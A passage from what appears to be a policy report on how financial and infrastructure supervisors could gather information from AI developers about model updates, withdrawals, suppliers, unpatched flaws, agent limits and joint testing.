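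In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 38% of authorities said they would hold the financial firm primarily accountable for harm from AI, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors agreed. That position is fair for the settlement connection, which the operator controls completely, but harder to defend for an unannounced update or a copy of the data on a subcontractor's server.

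### Energy, telecommunications and other infrastructure

Supervisors of other essential services need much of the same information, and a developer could give them several items without changing a word:

- the date and nature of changes to a model
- planned withdrawals, and which models would remain as a fallback
- incidents and near misses in the developer's own tests
- the cloud companies and data centres that the developer relies on

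These items describe the developer, so they are equally true for a bank, a power company and a mobile network. They also concern resilience, which matters to supervisors in every industry. UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies* reports that Giuseppe Siani of the Bank of Italy said in December that regulators were increasingly looking at the resilience of systems, rather than only assessing risks.

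All supervisors could use the same test results for general software such as Windows and Linux, but each industry also has its own programs. A bank supervisor would want results for the software that handles payment messages and account records, and an energy supervisor for the software that opens and closes switches on the grid. Developers are unlikely to own copies of these specialized programs, so each supervisor would have to help the testers obtain them.

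Banks and grid operators could use the same form to record what an agent may do, who approved it, what it did and how long it took to shut down, but they would need different limits. A bank might cap the value of payments an agent can send in an hour. A grid operator would care more about whether the agent can disconnect a hospital, and shutting the agent down safely may mean handing control to an engineer before it stops.

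Figures on use also need to be broken down by industry, and the EU's bank supervisors start with an advantage because they have the DORA registers. A count across industries would be useful too, because no supervisor could tell from its own figures whether the main banks, the electricity network and the largest mobile company in one country all depend on the same model. If they do, a single withdrawal could weaken all of them in the same week.

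The measures of damage are the most specific to finance. Banks must complete settlement by fixed times each day, and a rumour about one bank can make customers of another withdraw their money. Developers can't estimate the damage from a missed settlement deadline or a rumour, and supervisors shouldn't expect them to. Supervisors can make these estimates themselves once they know what failed and who depended on it.

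### Objections and possible answers

To prepare banks for a model update, a supervisor needs to know the version, the date, the tasks on which results changed noticeably and whether the old version will stay available. It doesn't need to know the model's internal workings. Developers do have secrets to protect, including how they train their models and which weaknesses they are still fixing, but a competitor would learn little from what the supervisor needs. Advance notice of a release could still be commercially valuable, so it would have to stay confidential for a while.

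Banks also have secrets to protect. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* points out that their lending decisions and fraud investigations could help a developer build products that competitors can then buy. If supervisors asked banks to give developers examples of model errors, some banks would worry about handing over that knowledge. Invented cases that resemble the real ones would reduce the problem, but they might leave out the unusual details that caused the error.

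The security objection is stronger, because a list of unpatched flaws is more likely to leak when more authorities hold it. But supervisors could manage with much less detail. Suppose a developer finds twelve serious flaws in a file-transfer program. It gives the full details to the program's maker and the national cyber agency, and tells bank supervisors only that a large set of patches for file-transfer software will arrive in about three weeks. Supervisors can then tell banks to keep specialists available and avoid other major changes that week.

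If even this limited warning leaks, attackers will know which kind of program to examine. Warning only large banks would put small ones at a disadvantage, but warning thousands of firms would make a leak likely. It may be safer to give every firm a few days' notice than to give some firms three weeks.

Customer privacy is easier to handle, because supervisors rarely need personal data from a developer. They need to know, for example, that a bank uses a model for fraud checks and roughly how many decisions the model makes, but not what any customer wrote to it. Logs of an agent's actions contain account details, but the bank holds those logs and its supervisor can already inspect them.

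If 30 authorities each ask a developer for seven items every quarter, the developer has to prepare 840 answers a year. With one common form that every authority accepts, it would prepare 28. The reduction in work matters most to smaller developers, and supervisors would also benefit from being able to compare the answers.

Agreeing on the form would be harder than filling it in. The FSB is the obvious host because it already has a common format for reporting operational incidents at financial firms. Michelle Bowman chairs the FSB committee that handled its AI practices, according to the address on a letter from a financial markets trade association (GFMA, 2026). She prefers lighter regulation, which could make her wary of new reporting, or could make her welcome a single short form as a way to avoid many long ones.

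The FSB's AI practices do not provide a global form for developers' reports. According to Orrick (2026), they are not meant to set an international standard, and the FSB did not develop them to deal with the risks of frontier models. A global form could cover updates, withdrawals and suppliers. But because China is a member of the FSB, information about unpatched flaws would have to be shared in smaller groups of countries that already share intelligence.

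American states may be able to share confidential safety reports on frontier models without creating a new institution. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that they use an existing platform for financial regulation. Developers would then not have to send the same report to each state. But the reports would be no more relevant to banks, and each state would still need someone who can interpret them.

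Joint testing would answer more of the objections. Supervisors could choose the programs, government institutes could test a new model on copies of them in an isolated laboratory, and the programs' makers could receive the detailed results. This would spare the developer from having to learn how banks work and supervisors from having to learn how to test a model. But the programs' makers would have to agree to the tests or at least provide copies, and some would fear bad publicity.

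Time is also short, because the American review before release lasts up to 30 days. If each program takes one tester three working days, four testers can cover twenty programs in fifteen working days. Two hundred programs would take them 150 working days, or about seven months, and the developer might have released another model by then. Supervisors would have to agree on a short list and accept that it will leave out some important software.

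None of these arrangements would work well for a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model the attacker in South Korea mainly used, does this, and 15% of financial firms in the Cambridge survey used its models. Such a developer has no full list of users, can't withdraw copies that people already have, and holds no logs from banks that run the model on their own computers. Supervisors would have to get information on use from the banks, and rely on government institutes to test what the model can do to the software those banks share.
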